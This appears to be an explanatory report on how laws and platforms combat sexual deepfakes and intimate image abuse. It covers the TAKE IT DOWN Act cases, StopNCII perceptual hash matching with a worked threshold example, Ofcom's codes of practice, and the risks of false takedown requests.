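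The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), he used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. If one developer had erased nudity from its model, he could still have used the others. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years in prison. The sentence is weak evidence of how courts will punish deepfakes alone, because he also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse.

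Prosecutors can also act against a site that would never answer a removal request. In June 2026, US authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first seizure of a domain under the Act. Italian police had reported the site to US authorities, who shared evidence with France, where police arrested a suspect. The operation required authorities in three countries to cooperate, but it removed far more images than individual requests could have.

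### Finding copies with fingerprints

Removing one copy of a picture doesn't stop somebody from uploading it again. *Hash matching* is meant to catch the later copies. In StopNCII, a free service from the British organisation SWGfL, it works roughly like this:

1. A woman selects the picture on her own phone or computer. Software on the device calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, and sends only the hash to StopNCII.
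2. StopNCII adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating platforms.
3. When somebody uploads a picture to one of these platforms, the platform calculates its hash in the same way and compares it with the list.
4. If two hashes are close enough, the platform blocks the upload or reviews it.

She can do this before anyone publishes the picture, for example if a former partner is threatening to. She does not have to send the picture to anyone, which matters to someone who has just lost control of it.

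The hash in a C2PA record changes if a single pixel does. Such cryptographic hashes find only exact copies, so anyone could defeat them by cropping the picture slightly. A *perceptual hash* changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. In a simple version, software shrinks the picture to eight rows of nine grey squares. It compares each square with the one to its right, writing 1 if the first is brighter and 0 if not. Each row gives eight digits, for a total of 64. Compressing the picture leaves most of these digits unchanged.

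The distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 have a distance of 1, while 10110010 and 01100110 have a distance of 4. The platform reports a match when

*distance(hash of upload, hash on list) ≤ t*

where *t* is a threshold that somebody has to choose.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a platform receives a million uploads a day and compares the hash of each with a list of a million 64-bit hashes. The uploads include 1,000 altered copies of listed pictures, and each bit of an altered copy's hash has a 10% chance of differing from the original's. If two pictures are unrelated, each bit of their hashes has a 50% chance of matching.

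| Threshold *t* | Altered copies caught | Altered copies missed | False matches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 220 | 780 | Fewer than 1 |
| 6 | 539 | 461 | About 5 |
| 8 | 813 | 187 | About 280 |
| 10 | 948 | 52 | About 10,000 |
| 12 | 990 | 10 | About 228,000 |

With *t* at 8, about three-quarters of the matches are correct. Raising *t* to 10 catches 135 more copies, but only about 9% of the matches are then correct. As with a large register of faces, there are many false matches because the platform makes so many comparisons, here a trillion a day. Longer hashes would separate copies from unrelated pictures better. But real pictures resemble one another more than random digits do, since many people pose in similar ways, so a real system could have more false matches than calculated here.

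### What Ofcom expects of platforms

The FTC only suggests hash matching, but Ofcom has recommended it in its codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. The measures took effect on 30 September 2026 and are separate from Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies the measures to services at high risk of intimate image abuse that mainly host pornography, store and share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. They also apply to large services at medium risk. A service can use another method but must then prove that it is equally effective (Ofcom, 2026). A company that fails in its legal duties faces the same maximum fine as X.

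Services should check pictures already on the site as well as new uploads. Ofcom doesn't set a threshold, but asks each service to strike an appropriate balance between precision (the share of matches that are correct) and recall (the share of copies caught). The service must record its reasons and review the balance at least every six months. According to Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), a service that favours recall will probably need people to check more of the matches. In the example above, moderators would have about 1,100 pictures a day to check at a threshold of 8, and about 11,000 at a threshold of 10.

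The rules also account for the fact that nobody at StopNCII sees the picture. Ofcom calls a hash "unverified" if nobody had confirmed that the picture was abusive by the time its hash was added to the list. The first time an upload matches such a hash, the service should review the upload. It can remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology. Without the initial review, somebody could get a rival's campaign poster blocked on many platforms at once by submitting its hash.

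By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name (*Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII's system. Several others had blocked UK visitors, but people in other countries can still see a British woman's picture on those services. Ofcom also planned to consult by the end of 2026 on changes to its codes, because UK law now requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a report.

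### Whether takedown and matching work

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) says the evidence suggests that hash matching is effective at detecting these images, but gives no figures. Matching plausibly catches many copies, since most people who repost a picture probably don't alter it much. It is less clear how much this reduces the number of people who see the picture, because a blocked user can try a site that doesn't use the list.

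Evidence on takedowns suggests that platforms respond to legal pressure. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes an audit in which researchers reported AI-generated nude images to X. The company removed the images far more quickly when the reports alleged copyright infringement than when they cited X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. The images were of the same kind, so the difference was probably due to the consequences of ignoring each type of report. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* explains that platforms have procedures for copyright complaints because they could otherwise face ruinous liability.

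That is encouraging for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which penalizes platforms for ignoring a report about consent. But the evidence is indirect, since the audit didn't test the new duty. Techdirt, which is critical of the Act's takedown rules, wants platforms to publish figures on how the rules are working. The number of requests and removals would help, but to judge whether victims are better off, researchers would also need to know how long pictures stay up and how often they reappear.

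### Pictures that nobody reports

People can report an intimate image only if they know it exists. One survivor told STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* that women who realise only later that someone drugged and raped them start "trawling the internet" for pictures of themselves. She thinks the sites should be responsible for finding such material. Ofcom replies that victims need to report an image only once through a service like StopNCII. That spares them from reporting every copy, but it doesn't help them discover the first one. It also doesn't help people discover deepfakes of themselves that circulate among strangers.

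Generative AI also weakens matching, because a generator produces a different picture each time. The UK government's *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes* describes the purpose of matching as preventing the return of "known" images. If a man makes twenty sexual pictures of a colleague and she reports one, the other nineteen may have hashes that match nothing on the list. Loosening the matching threshold enough to catch every version could also block the holiday photograph she posted herself, because an undressed version of it may have the same pose and background. Removal therefore can't replace a safeguard in the image editor, which can refuse all twenty requests.

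Images are harder still to remove from private channels. Ofcom's matching measure covers only content that people communicate publicly. The American duty extends to messaging platforms, but a woman can't identify a picture in a group chat she has never seen. Scanning private messages would catch more copies, but it would mean checking everybody's conversations.

### False reports and lawful speech

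People can also try to have a picture removed by falsely claiming that it is non-consensual. The Verge Today (2026) reports experts' fears that the Act could do little to help victims and, at worst, make online censorship easier. The Act's text partly supports the second fear. A platform faces a penalty if it wrongly keeps a picture up, but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith because unlawful publication seemed apparent. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no way to contest the removal and sets no penalty for a false request.

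Suppose a platform thinks there is only a 10% chance that a request is genuine. If ignoring a genuine request always brought the full penalty, keeping the picture up would have an expected cost of about $5,300. A single post is worth almost nothing to the platform, so it will remove the picture. In practice the expected cost is lower, because the FTC won't discover every failure and the Act requires only reasonable compliance, but the incentive still favours removal.

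A hostile former partner could get an adult performer's lawful work removed by pretending to be her or to act for her. The platform receives a signature and contact details, which don't establish who sent them. Hash matching has a similar weakness because Ofcom lets services use software to review a first match, and software that recognises a nude can't tell whether the person shown agreed to its publication. The review would catch a campaign poster wrongly submitted for matching much more reliably than a consensual nude.

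The removal duty can also apply to newsworthy images. If someone posts a photograph of a senator exposing himself to an employee, the poster has a good defence against prosecution because the picture shows a matter of public concern. But the senator could still ask a social network to take it down, because Congress included the public-concern test only in the offences involving adults, not in the removal duty.

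Victims' advocates reply that delay also causes harm. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, says every minute that such an image stays online is harmful and that it is critical to act before the image circulates. A platform can restore a picture that it removed by mistake, but if it leaves a picture up while it investigates, viewers can save copies that nobody can take back. SWGfL estimates that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year.

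This is a strong argument for removing pictures quickly, but it depends on platforms restoring the lawful ones. Ofcom's codes provide for appeals and for correcting the hash list. Congress could add a right to contest a removal and a penalty for knowingly false requests without changing the 48-hour limit. The picture should stay down until the platform has considered the challenge, because a man who posts a picture without a woman's consent may also claim falsely that she agreed.
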